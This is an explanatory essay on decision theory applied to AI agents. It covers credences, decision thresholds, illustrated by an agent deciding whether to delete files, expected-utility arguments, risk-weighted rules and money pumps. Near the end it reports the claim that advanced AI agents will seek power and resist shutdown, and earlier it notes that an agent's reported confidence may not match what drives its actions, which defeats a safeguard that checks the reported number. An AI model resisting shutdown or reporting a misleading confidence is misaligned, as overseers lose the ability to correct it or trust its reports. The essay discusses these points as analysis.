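# How AI agents should act on degrees of confidence without certainty

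## What does it mean to choose from a degree of confidence?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know for sure what will result. *Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2014) defines an agent as anything with the resources to represent, evaluate and change its environment in a coherent way. This includes people, firms and, for practical purposes, AI agents. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that runs commands, sends messages or deletes files on someone's behalf. It almost never has proof that an action will turn out well, so it must choose between acting and holding back based on evidence that supports some conclusions more strongly than others.

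### The parts of a decision

Decision theorists usually lay a choice out as a table. The rows are the acts open to the agent, and the columns are states of the world, the facts outside the agent's control on which the result depends. Each cell holds the outcome of performing that act in that state. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year in one's home town. There are two states, one in which the boat is seaworthy and one in which it is not. Going to sea brings a year without storm damage if the boat is seaworthy and a year with storm damage if it is not, while staying at home brings life as usual in both states.

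To get from the table to a choice, the agent needs two sets of numbers. The first set is the agent's credences in the states. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1, insofar as it guides what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credence to action through betting. On a simple version of the idea, someone with credence 0.8 in a proposition should find $80 an acceptable price for a bet that pays $100 if the proposition is true. The statistician Dennis Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, prefers a comparison with an urn. Suppose an urn holds N balls, R of them red, and you think an event is exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball. Your credence in the event is then R/N.

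Neither device is foolproof. A person who hates gambling may refuse a cheap bet on something she is very sure of. Lindley himself raises the case of a nuclear explosion within 50 miles of you next year, where a £10,000 prize would be worth less to you because you would be fleeing radiation. In both cases the agent cares about something besides the prize, so its choices don't accurately reflect its credence.

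The other set of numbers is the utilities, which measure how good each outcome is by the agent's own goals. Because the agent has to average utilities, their sizes matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two pairs of outcomes at even chances. If the utilities are 2 and 4 in one pair and 0 and 5 in the other, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but gives the second pair the higher average, 5 against 3.

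The agent's attitude to lotteries determines the relative distances between outcomes. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4; if Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok has utility 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the relative distances stay the same.

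The expected utility of an act A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state that leads to it:

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

Here S₁ to Sₘ are the possible states, exactly one of which obtains, and O₁ to Oₘ are the outcomes of A in those states. The expected utility rule is to choose an act for which this sum is highest. Thoma assigns a utility of 200 to going to sea in a seaworthy boat, 20 to going in a leaky one and 100 to staying home, with an even chance that the boat is seaworthy. Going to sea then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than the 100 for staying home. The calculation assumes that the states do not depend on the act. Bradley finds this condition in the statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory.

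### Why the agent may never be certain

Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, argued that an agent should not start with credences of 0 or 1 about the world, the values at which weighting by credence would become unnecessary. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the old probability is 0, the new one is 0 whatever the evidence. A probability of 1 can't change either, because it gives the negation a probability of 0. Lindley therefore proposed that no possible value of an unknown quantity should have probability 0. He named this requirement Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken" (quoted in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's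 Law*).

An agent can be certain of some things it works out by logic. For example, an agent that has accurately calculated the millionth digit of π may give its answer probability 1. But a claim such as "these files have a backup" could be false no matter how many logs and status messages support it.

Lindley illustrates what goes wrong without the rule. A scientist watches a long sequence of ones and zeros, certain from the start that each digit is an independent draw with a one-half chance of being a one. After a hundred zeros in a row, she still gives probability one half to a one coming next. She has broken no law of probability, but she can learn nothing from the hundred zeros because she gave zero weight to every other value of that chance. Another scientist, who spreads some weight over all the possible values, would by now expect another zero. But if he gave no weight to the possibility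 that each digit depends on the one before, he can't learn to predict a sequence that strictly alternates. Lindley advises working with a simple model that has probability near 1, while leaving enough probability for alternatives to abandon the model when the data look strange.

Cromwell's rule tells an agent to keep its credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every proposition that could be true or false. The rule is advice, not a theorem. Lindley offered it as an addition to the usual axioms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Bayesians disagree about whether coherence requires it. An agent that violates the rule may be consistent, but if it is certain of something false, Bayesian updating can't correct the mistake.

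There is some friction between this advice and the ordinary way of learning. To conditionalize on a piece of evidence E, an agent drops its credence in every possibility incompatible with E to 0 and scales up the rest until they sum to 1, so that E itself ends at 1. Lindley accepted this for what the agent has actually observed, and kept his rule for what it has not. Often, though, the observation is itself doubtful. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, sets two conditions under which conditioning on a proposition is right: the agent now fully believes the proposition, and the relevance of that proposition to everything else has not changed in the updating. Jeffrey's rule of updating keeps the second condition and gives up the first. Let E₁ to Eₙ be propositions of which exactly one is true, p the old credences and q the new ones. If experience has shifted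 the agent's credences in the E's, then for any proposition A

q(A) = p(A | E₁)·q(E₁) + … + p(A | Eₙ)·q(Eₙ)

where p(A | E₁) is the old credence in A on the supposition that E₁ is true. When one of the E's goes to 1, the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* gives as the most familiar occasion for it evidence that an agent has only partly perceived or remembered.

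Suppose an agent wants to know whether some files have a backup. Its credence that last night's backup job finished is 0.6. Its credence that the files have a backup is 0.995 if the job finished and 0.5 if it didn't, since an older copy may exist. Its overall credence in a backup is therefore 0.995 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.797. The agent then reads a garbled log line that looks like a report of success, and its credence that the job finished rises to 0.95. By Jeffrey's rule, its credence in a backup becomes 0.995 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.97. If it had instead taken the line at face value and conditioned on the job having finished, its credence in a backup would have become 0.995.

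The 0.95 comes from the agent's response to the garbled line, not from the rule, so a bad response gives a bad result. The rule also requires that the conditional credences not change. If the garbling is itself a sign that the backup disk is failing, 0.995 is no longer the right figure for a job that finished, and the formula does not apply as it stands. Some relevant news does not fit either rule directly. Diaconis and Zabell imagine someone who has assigned probabilities to the eight possible results of three trials of a new operation, and who then hears from a colleague that another hospital has performed it 100 times with 80 successes. The report is clearly relevant, but it doesn't correspond to any set of the eight results, so the person can't condition on it in the original set-up.

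### The decision threshold

So the agent has to choose at 0.97, or at whatever degree of confidence its evidence supports. Many such choices are between acting and not acting, and one unknown fact determines whether acting is right. There are then two possible mistakes, and they are seldom equally bad. In *Decision Theory*, Hansson (1994) gives the example of a court, which can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and asks what principle it should apply if it considers convicting the innocent more serious.

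For two-way choices the expected utility formula gives an exact answer. Let p be the probability that the act is right. Call the cost of a wrong act C_act: this is how much worse off the agent is for having acted, compared with holding back, when acting was a mistake. Call the cost of a wrong omission C_omit: this is how much the agent forgoes by holding back when it should have acted. Acting in place of holding gains C_omit with probability p and loses C_act with probability 1 − p, so

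EU(act) − EU(hold) = p·C_omit − (1 − p)·C_act

This is above zero when p·(C_act + C_omit) is greater than C_act, that is, when

p > C_act / (C_act + C_omit)

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has higher expected utility than not acting. If the court considers a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, its threshold for convicting is 10/11, about 0.91. The threshold can also be below one half. In Thoma's boat example, sailing when the boat is unseaworthy loses 100 − 20 = 80 and staying when it is seaworthy loses 200 − 100 = 100, so sailing is worthwhile if the probability that the boat is seaworthy is above 80/180, about 0.44.

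Suppose an AI agent is asked to free disk space and may delete files that it believes are backed up. Deleting a file gains a little space, but it destroys somebody's work if the file has no backup.

| | The files have a backup | The files have no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | −99 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Deleting wrongly is 99 units of utility worse than holding, and holding wrongly is 1 unit worse than deleting, so the threshold for deleting is 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99. At credence p that deleting is right, deleting has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−99) = 100p − 99. Holding has expected utility 0 at every credence.

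| Credence that a backup exists | Expected utility of deleting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −9.0 | Hold |
| 0.97 | −2.0 | Hold |
| 0.99 | 0 | Either |
| 0.995 | +0.5 | Delete |

At 0.97 the agent is very confident, but it should still leave the files alone. If it made a hundred such deletions and 97 were correct, it would gain 97 and lose 3 × 99 = 297. An agent that treated the garbled log line as certain would reach 0.995 and delete the files, while one that kept its 5% doubt about the line would stay at about 0.97 and not delete them. A credence of exactly 1 exceeds every threshold of this kind, however large the possible loss, which is a further reason to be wary of it.

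The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the choice of scale doesn't affect it. Multiplying every utility in the table by 4 and adding 1 changes the costs to 396 and 4 but leaves the threshold at 0.99. But someone has to choose the ratio. An operator who accepts the table implicitly judges that leaving the files in place is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.99 chance of a clean deletion and a 0.01 chance of a disaster.

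The table is crude because it leaves out partial backups and files that would not be missed. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that an agent is rational in using a coarse table like this to the extent that it has good reason to think a fully detailed one would lead to the same choice. Most real agents could also check the backup before deciding, but for now this one can only delete or hold.

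### Which rule, how good the numbers, and who can read them

The verdict that the agent should hold at 0.97 can be wrong in different ways, and it helps to distinguish them.

Someone could accept the credence and the utilities and still reject the rule. An agent that believes anything with a credence above 0.95, and acts on whatever it believes, would delete the files. An agent that compares only the worst outcomes of its options would hold off, even at a credence of 0.9999. Neither agent has made an arithmetic mistake, so showing that either is wrong requires an argument for expected utility.

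The probabilities may also be inaccurate. Suppose an agent follows the formula and deletes a file whenever its credence that a backup exists is 0.995, but only 95% of such files have one. It expects to gain half a point per deletion but loses 4 on average. Its arithmetic is correct, but its probabilities are poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match the actual frequencies. A single lost file is weak evidence of poor calibration, because even if 0.995 were accurate, about one deletion in two hundred would destroy a file with no backup.

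Finally, the agent may be unable to tell what its credence is. Lindley assumes only that you would wish to measure your uncertainty if you knew how, and he adds that someone who cannot measure the distance to the moon need not doubt that there is one. An AI agent's stated confidence, the probability it reports when asked, can differ widely from the credence it acts on. It may report 0.97 but delete files in exactly the cases where an agent with credence 0.995 would. A safeguard that compares the reported number with 0.99 would then be checking a number that does not determine what the agent does.

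How much this matters depends on what the expected utility rule is for. Thoma distinguishes using the rule as a standard for judging choices from using it as a guide that the agent consults while choosing, and notes that it could be a good standard but a bad guide if most agents are bad at working out expected utilities and do better with simpler methods. The threshold of 0.99 is little help as a guide to an agent that cannot read its own credence, but it still applies as a standard. The agent could meet that standard without any calculation, provided that whatever produces its choices leads it to delete in the right cases and hold in the others.

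## Why maximise expected utility, and what do the arguments prove?

Defenders of expected utility can show that an agent with a different decision rule chooses badly only by arguing from something that agent accepts. They have tried several arguments, each of which depends on a premise that some careful philosophers reject.

### The long-run argument

The laws of large numbers imply that if an agent makes enough independent choices, its average utility per choice will very likely be close to the average of their expected utilities. Deleting a file at credence 0.97 has an expected utility of −2, so an agent that keeps making such deletions will almost surely end up worse off than one that holds. Defenders of maximising expected utility conclude from this that the agent should not make even one such deletion.

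Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, finds two faults in this. First, a sequence of choices can be good overall even if some of the choices in it are bad. Second, the theorems concern the limit of an infinite sequence, while real agents make finitely many choices and never reach certainty. Suppose an agent makes 100 independent deletions, each with a 0.995 chance that a backup exists. Its expected total is +50. Its actual total will be +100 with probability about 0.61, zero with probability about 0.30, and −100 or worse with probability about 0.09. Holding all 100 times can't lose anything, so an agent that cares only about worst outcomes will still prefer to hold.

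A defender of the expected utility rule can't just say that the agent should prefer whichever course is more likely to turn out better. A single deletion at credence 0.97 has a 97% chance of turning out better than holding, yet the rule forbids it. The defender needs a principle that weighs the chance of a loss against its size, and as Easwaran points out, that seems to amount to assuming the expected utility rule. Independence is also a strong assumption for files. If one faulty disk holds all the backups, a hundred deletions succeed or fail together, so they amount to a single choice rather than a long run.

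### Deriving the numbers from preferences

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took a different approach in 1944. They began with an agent's preferences among lotteries and worked out which preferences can be described as maximising expected utility. Their theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in full, rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
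- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with chance p of A and otherwise C to a lottery with chance p of B and otherwise C, for any C and any p above zero.

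An agent satisfies all four if and only if it ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The file example shows roughly how the proof works. A clean deletion is the best outcome, a lost file is the worst, and holding is in between. The axioms guarantee some chance q at which the agent is indifferent between holding and a lottery with chance q of a clean deletion and chance 1 − q of a lost file. Independence then lets us replace holding with that lottery wherever it appears in a larger one. Every lottery therefore reduces to one between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers whichever gives the best outcome a higher chance. If q is 0.99, and we give a lost file −99 and a clean deletion 1, then holding gets 0. These are the utilities in the original table. On this approach, they don't explain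 why the agent's threshold is 0.99, because they are derived from its indifference at 0.99.

Some people reject continuity because they would not accept any risk of death for $10. The Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny chance that a car will kill them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the chances as given. An agent unsure whether the files have a backup isn't given any chances and must rely on its own credences. In 1954 Savage proved a theorem for this case that derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. These are preferences among acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Suppose the agent can win the same prize by betting either that the files have a backup or that a ball drawn from an urn with 90 red balls in 100 will be red. If it prefers to bet on the backup,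 Savage takes this to mean that it considers a backup more probable than a red ball. By varying the number of red balls, we could estimate its credence.

For this to work in general, Savage needed six axioms. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent ignores those states when comparing the acts. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and it plays the same role as independence. The agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state, and the size of a prize doesn't affect which event it would rather bet on. It prefers some outcomes to others. Finally, the states can be divided finely enough that adding a very bad or very good outcome in a small enough event won't reverse a strict preference. If an agent satisfies all six axioms, it ranks acts by expected utility, relative to exactly one probability function.

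These conditions are demanding. Every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, so the agent must have preferences about some acts that nobody could perform, such as one that results in drinking lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. The sure-thing principle is plausible only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. If the "backup" is a mirrored folder that copies every deletion, for example, deleting a file affects whether a copy exists, so we have to redraw the table with different states. But to know which states the agent regards as independent of its acts, we must already know something about its beliefs, which Savage set out to derive.

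### What a representation theorem leaves open

Savage's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms behaves as if it had particular credences and maximised expected utility. But Easwaran notes that such theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct match the agent's actual degrees of belief. He credits Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg with criticising the assumption that they do.

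Lyle Zynda observed that other descriptions fit the same preferences equally well. Suppose we replace an agent's probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that a credence of 0.995 in a backup becomes 9.955. These numbers run from 1 to 10, so they break the laws of probability. But if we also say that the agent weights each utility by (b − 1)/9, we predict exactly the same choices. Savage's uniqueness result doesn't exclude this, because it covers only descriptions that combine a probability function with the expected utility formula. On Richard Jeffrey's theory, which avoids Savage's impossible acts, even descriptions of that kind aren't unique, and the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

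It is also unclear whether the theorem gives any advice. If an agent's probabilities and utilities are whatever numbers fit its preferences, its preferences can't conflict with them. Suppose an agent deletes files at credence 0.97 and holds at 0.96, and its owner thinks deleting at 0.97 is reckless. We can still represent the agent as maximising expected utility, with a lost file about 28 times as bad as a missed deletion and a threshold of about 0.965. To say that it should have held, the owner needs utilities that come from somewhere other than the agent's choices. Lara Buchak (2009), reviewing *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reports a related argument by the book's author, José Luis Bermúdez. If utility only measures preference, and choices reveal preference, the theory requires an agent to be consistent but can't restrict what it chooses in a new situation.

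### Starting from probabilities and dominance

Easwaran reverses the order of explanation, taking probabilities and utilities as given and using them to work out what an agent ought to prefer. He begins with the dominance principle that an agent should prefer one act to another if it does better in every state. He then adds cases in which the agent should be indifferent. If it should prefer A to B, and be indifferent between B and C, it should prefer A to C. Each new kind of indifference therefore extends the set of required preferences, and Easwaran checks that the extensions never contradict earlier requirements. With some natural assumptions, he recovers every preference that expected utility requires.

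A simple version of the argument works for the files. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable states, and a backup exists in 995 of them. Deleting has a utility of 1 in each of those states and −99 in each of the other five. Assume that an agent should be indifferent when we take some utility away in one state and add the same amount in an equally probable state. We can then take 0.5 from each of the 995 good states, 497.5 in total, and add 99.5 to each of the five bad states. This gives a levelled act with a utility of 0.5 in every state. Holding has a utility of 0 in every state, so the levelled act dominates it. Since the agent should be indifferent between the levelled act and deleting, it should delete. With only 970 good states, the levelled act would have a utility of −2 in every state, so holding would dominate it and the agent should hold.

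The argument uses the agent's real credences as its probabilities and needs neither the long run nor a representation theorem. It depends mainly on the assumption about moving utility between states. Someone who cares about risk will object that levelling utility across states does change something, because it removes the possibility of disaster. Easwaran doesn't claim to have a decisive case against the orthodox view, and he designed his construction so that people who disagree with one step can replace it and keep the rest.

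### Allais's choices

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described a set of choices in which many people seem to care about risk in just this way. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, presents the choices as depending on a random draw of a whole number from 1 to 100. With the usual prizes they are:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
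| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 makes them rich for certain. They also prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably get nothing either way and L4 has a much larger prize. Yet L1 and L2 differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and on those tickets L1 has the same prizes as L3, and L2 has the same prizes as L4. By independence, anyone who prefers L1 to L2 should prefer L3 to L4.

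No choice of utilities removes the conflict. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring L1 to L2 requires

u(1) > 0.89·u(1) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0), which simplifies to 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

Preferring L4 to L3 requires

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0), which simplifies to 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

The two results contradict each other, however much or little the person values money.

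A review of Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* distinguishes three responses: we can call the preferences irrational, redescribe the outcomes, or give up expected utility. Redescription has some appeal because winning nothing after turning down a certain million is more painful than winning nothing when that was always likely. If we count the regret as part of the outcome, L1 and L2 no longer match L3 and L4. But the Encyclopedia notes that the same move could explain away any violation of the theory. Redescription therefore needs a limit on which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. It also doesn't cover someone who feels no regret and just wants to avoid risking the million.

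### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Buchak takes the third option. In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012) she objects that expected utility doesn't let an agent care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum. Her alternative adds a risk function r to the usual probabilities and utilities. To apply it, order the outcomes from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility of the gamble is

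REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that this is the same as expected utility if r(p) = p. The agent is risk-averse if r(p) lies below p, as with r(p) = p², because improvements then get less weight, and risk-seeking if r(p) lies above p, as with the square root of p. With r(p) = p², the formula gives the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from the gamble.

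This function fits Allais's choices. In an example that Thoma and Weisberg discuss, $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. L1 then has a value of 1, and L2 has a value of 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so the agent prefers L1. L3 has a value of 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and L4 has a value of 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the agent prefers L4. Expected utility ranks L2 above L1, because L2 has an expected utility of 1.09 and L1 has 1.

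For the agent that may delete files, the worst result of deleting is −99 and a clean deletion is 100 better, so

REU(delete) = −99 + r(p) × 100

This is positive when r(p) is above 0.99. If r(p) = p², p must be above √0.99, or about 0.995.

| Credence that a backup exists | Expected utility of deleting | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | −2.0 | −4.91 |
| 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |
| 0.995 | +0.5 | +0.0025 |
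| 0.999 | +0.9 | +0.80 |

So the agent now tolerates a 0.5% chance of error instead of 1%. In the earlier boat example, the change reverses the decision. Going to sea at even odds is worth 20 + 0.25 × 180 = 65, less than the 100 for staying home.

An observer who saw only the deletions couldn't tell whether the agent follows Buchak's rule. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would have the same threshold if it considered a lost file about 198.5 times as bad as a missed deletion. The observer could tell risk aversion from greater concern about the loss only by looking at a pattern across several choices, like Allais's. An operator who wants a more cautious agent could change either the utilities or the rule. The two changes lead to different behaviour when the agent makes many choices.

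At a credence of 0.993, which lies between the two thresholds, deleting a file has an expected utility of +0.3 but a risk-weighted value of about −0.4, so Buchak's agent does not delete the file. If the agent instead has to accept or refuse 1,000 independent deletions at that credence as a package, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the package has a risk-weighted value of about +150. The agent would therefore refuse each deletion on its own but accept them all together. Anyone who uses such a rule has to decide whether to apply it to one file, a day's work or everything the agent will ever do.

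### Money pumps and plans

Suppose the agent faces the 1,000 deletions one by one and learns the result of each before the next. It won't delete the last file, because by then only a single gamble remains. It can foresee this, so the second-to-last deletion is also a single gamble, and it will decline that too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier file, so the agent deletes nothing and gets 0, although it values the plan of deleting everything at about +150. An expected utility maximiser doesn't have this problem, because it values the plan at the sum of the values of the individual deletions.

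Critics of rules like Buchak's have a stronger version of the objection, in which the agent pays for something it could have had for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such cases to defend all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He introduces the idea with the example of a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each switch to a contract the professor likes better, and after three switches the professor is back at the first contract and $60 poorer.

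A professor who foresaw the later offers would stop trading early, so Gustafsson needs a better money pump. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A for a small fee. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if the professor refuses that, to swap A for C. The professor would accept C at the last offer and, foreseeing this, would accept B at the second, because the professor prefers B to C. The first offer is therefore a choice between A with a fee and B. The professor prefers A with the fee and pays it, even though refusing every offer would have kept A for free.

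A similar money pump works against someone with Allais's preferences. She starts with a coin toss that gives her L3 on heads and L2 on tails. After the toss, but before the number is drawn, an exploiter will offer to swap L3 for L4 or L2 for L1, depending on the result, for a fee small enough that she would accept. But a coin toss between L4 and L1 has the same overall chances as the one she started with: 45% for nothing, 50% for $1 million and 5% for $5 million. She can see in advance that the swaps will cost her money without changing those chances. If the exploiter offers at the start to go away for a smaller fee, she will pay it.

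The argument doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet such an exploiter. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation where they would force an agent into a loss like this, because being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. An engineer who only wants an agent to do well in the situations it will face can reject that premise. The argument also assumes that what is rational at a given point depends only on the options still open, not on what the agent planned or turned down earlier. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.

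Many defenders of rules that violate independence reject separability and recommend resolute choice, in which the agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then sticks to it. A resolute agent would delete all 1,000 files, and a resolute holder of Allais's preferences would refuse every swap. Buchak's premise that an agent may care about the global properties of a gamble gives this reply some support. A plan is also a gamble, so it's not obvious why the agent must judge the end of the plan separately from the rest. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) answers related objections about Allais's preferences and about bets that guarantee a loss.

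Gustafsson replies that a resolute agent has to act against its own preference when the time comes. If it has described the outcomes fully, that preference already reflects everything it cares about, including any value it places on keeping to plans. If it avoids the conflict by changing its preferences when it adopts the plan, it concedes that the original ones were defective. This is a serious difficulty for resolute choice, but whether it's worse than being exploited depends on whether we judge an agent by each choice or by all its choices together. For software, this is partly a design question, because an engineer can build a system that commits to a plan at the start and doesn't reconsider.

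Continuity is harder to defend with a money-pump argument. Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small change in the chances. This is one of several puzzles about very small probabilities.

### Do coherence theorems show that capable AI agents will maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI safety use these results to predict what advanced AI agents will be like. They claim that theorems show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. They expect a sufficiently advanced AI agent to avoid dominated strategies, so they conclude that it will be representable as an expected utility maximiser. They often add that such an agent is likely to seek power and resist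 being shut down.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but they do not concern dominated strategies. Arguments about bets that guarantee a loss constrain an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are not theorems in Thornley's sense because they rest on substantive premises. Thornley concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms rely on it.

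An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An indifferent agent would prefer the egg if a dollar were added to it, but an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference. Having to choose between the two doesn't rule out a gap, because the agent may pick arbitrarily.

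The gap might let somebody exploit the agent. Suppose the agent has the egg and swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. It is permitted to make both swaps because it never gives up something it prefers to what it gets, yet it ends up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't require it to make either swap, and Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it previously turned down. An agent that follows this policy and has given up the egg will keep the album. He argues that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, the policy protects it from every money pump used to argue for completeness and never requires it to act against a preference.

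Gustafsson has a longer pump in which an agent with gaps must pay at the first step, but it also assumes separability, so having given up the egg can't be a reason to refuse the egg minus a dollar. Under Thornley's policy, it is a reason. His agent is in a better position than a resolute agent with Allais's preferences, which has to choose something it likes less. Thornley's agent only has to use its history to choose between options when it prefers neither. It keeps the album only after turning down the egg, and with a different history it might choose the other way. That is a reply to the objection that an agent which reliably keeps the album in such cases has in effect acquired a preference for it.

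A critic commenting on the post offered a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and no cycle of switches can extract money from it. If it would pay to move from world A to world B and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences, which is not enough to establish that agents should maximise expected utility. The critic acknowledged that assuming a price for every switch already assumes completeness.

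By the end they disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had just left an assumption unstated. The critic agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous. He thought one also has to argue that AI systems will have goals, and that there are plausible ways to do so without relying on coherence.

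## When may the nearly certain be treated as certain, and the nearly impossible as impossible?

An agent usually simplifies before applying any decision rule. When deciding whether to delete a file, for example, it may assume that the backup job finished, although its credence in that is only 0.995. Treating the job's success as certain means treating its failure as impossible, so rounding a high credence up to 1 is the same operation as rounding a low one down to 0. Philosophers, however, mostly discuss rounding up as a question about belief and rounding down as a question about long-shot gambles.

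According to Ross and Schroeder's *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2011), an agent treats a proposition as true when it evaluates its options by the same procedure it would use on the supposition that the proposition is true. The definition also covers treating the nearly impossible as impossible, which amounts to treating its negation as true. The agent's credence can stay at 0.995 for use in later decisions, so treating the proposition as true is compatible with Cromwell's rule.

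### What rounding saves, and when it is safe

In an example of Ross and Schroeder's, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and gets him to the shop on time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop near the shop and he will have to pay a $5 fine, so it costs him $4.50 on average. Suppose there is also one chance in 10,000 that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. Including this chance doubles his work, because his decision table needs four columns instead of two, but the average costs only rise to $3.0003 and $4.5002, so he still chooses the express.

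Each further yes-or-no doubt doubles the number of columns in a decision table, so twenty of them would require more than a million. Savage accepted that an agent has to treat some uncertain consequences as if they were sure. The agent cannot always work out beforehand whether to ignore a doubt, because that calculation would either include every possibility, which is the work the agent was trying to avoid, or ignore some of them without a prior calculation.

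An agent that treats the nearly certain as certain loses any record of how likely it is to be wrong. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) quotes Julia Staffel's view that someone who relies on an outright belief rules out the possibility that it is false, while someone who reasons from a high credence does not. Once the agent has ruled out an error, it also stops considering how bad that error would be.

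We can work out when this is harmless. Let ε be the total probability of everything the agent ignores. Let D be the expected advantage of its preferred option over the alternative in the possibilities that remain, and let R be the most by which that option could do worse in the ones it ignores. The option's true advantage is at least

(1 − ε)·D − ε·R

so rounding can lead to a worse choice only if ε·R is greater than (1 − ε)·D. For the agent deleting files, D is 1 and R is 99. At a credence of 0.995, ε·R is 0.495 and (1 − ε)·D is 0.995, so the agent can safely ignore the chance that there is no backup. At 0.97 the figures are 2.97 and 0.97, and ignoring it leads to a bad deletion. The test depends on the total probability of everything ignored and on how much the agent could lose, so no fixed level of credence is safe for every choice.

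### The Lockean threshold and the lottery

The simplest policy is to round every credence above a fixed threshold up to 1. On the Lockean view, named after the philosopher John Locke, believing something just means having a credence in it that exceeds such a threshold, for example 0.98. Unlike the decision threshold, this one doesn't depend on how bad an error would be.

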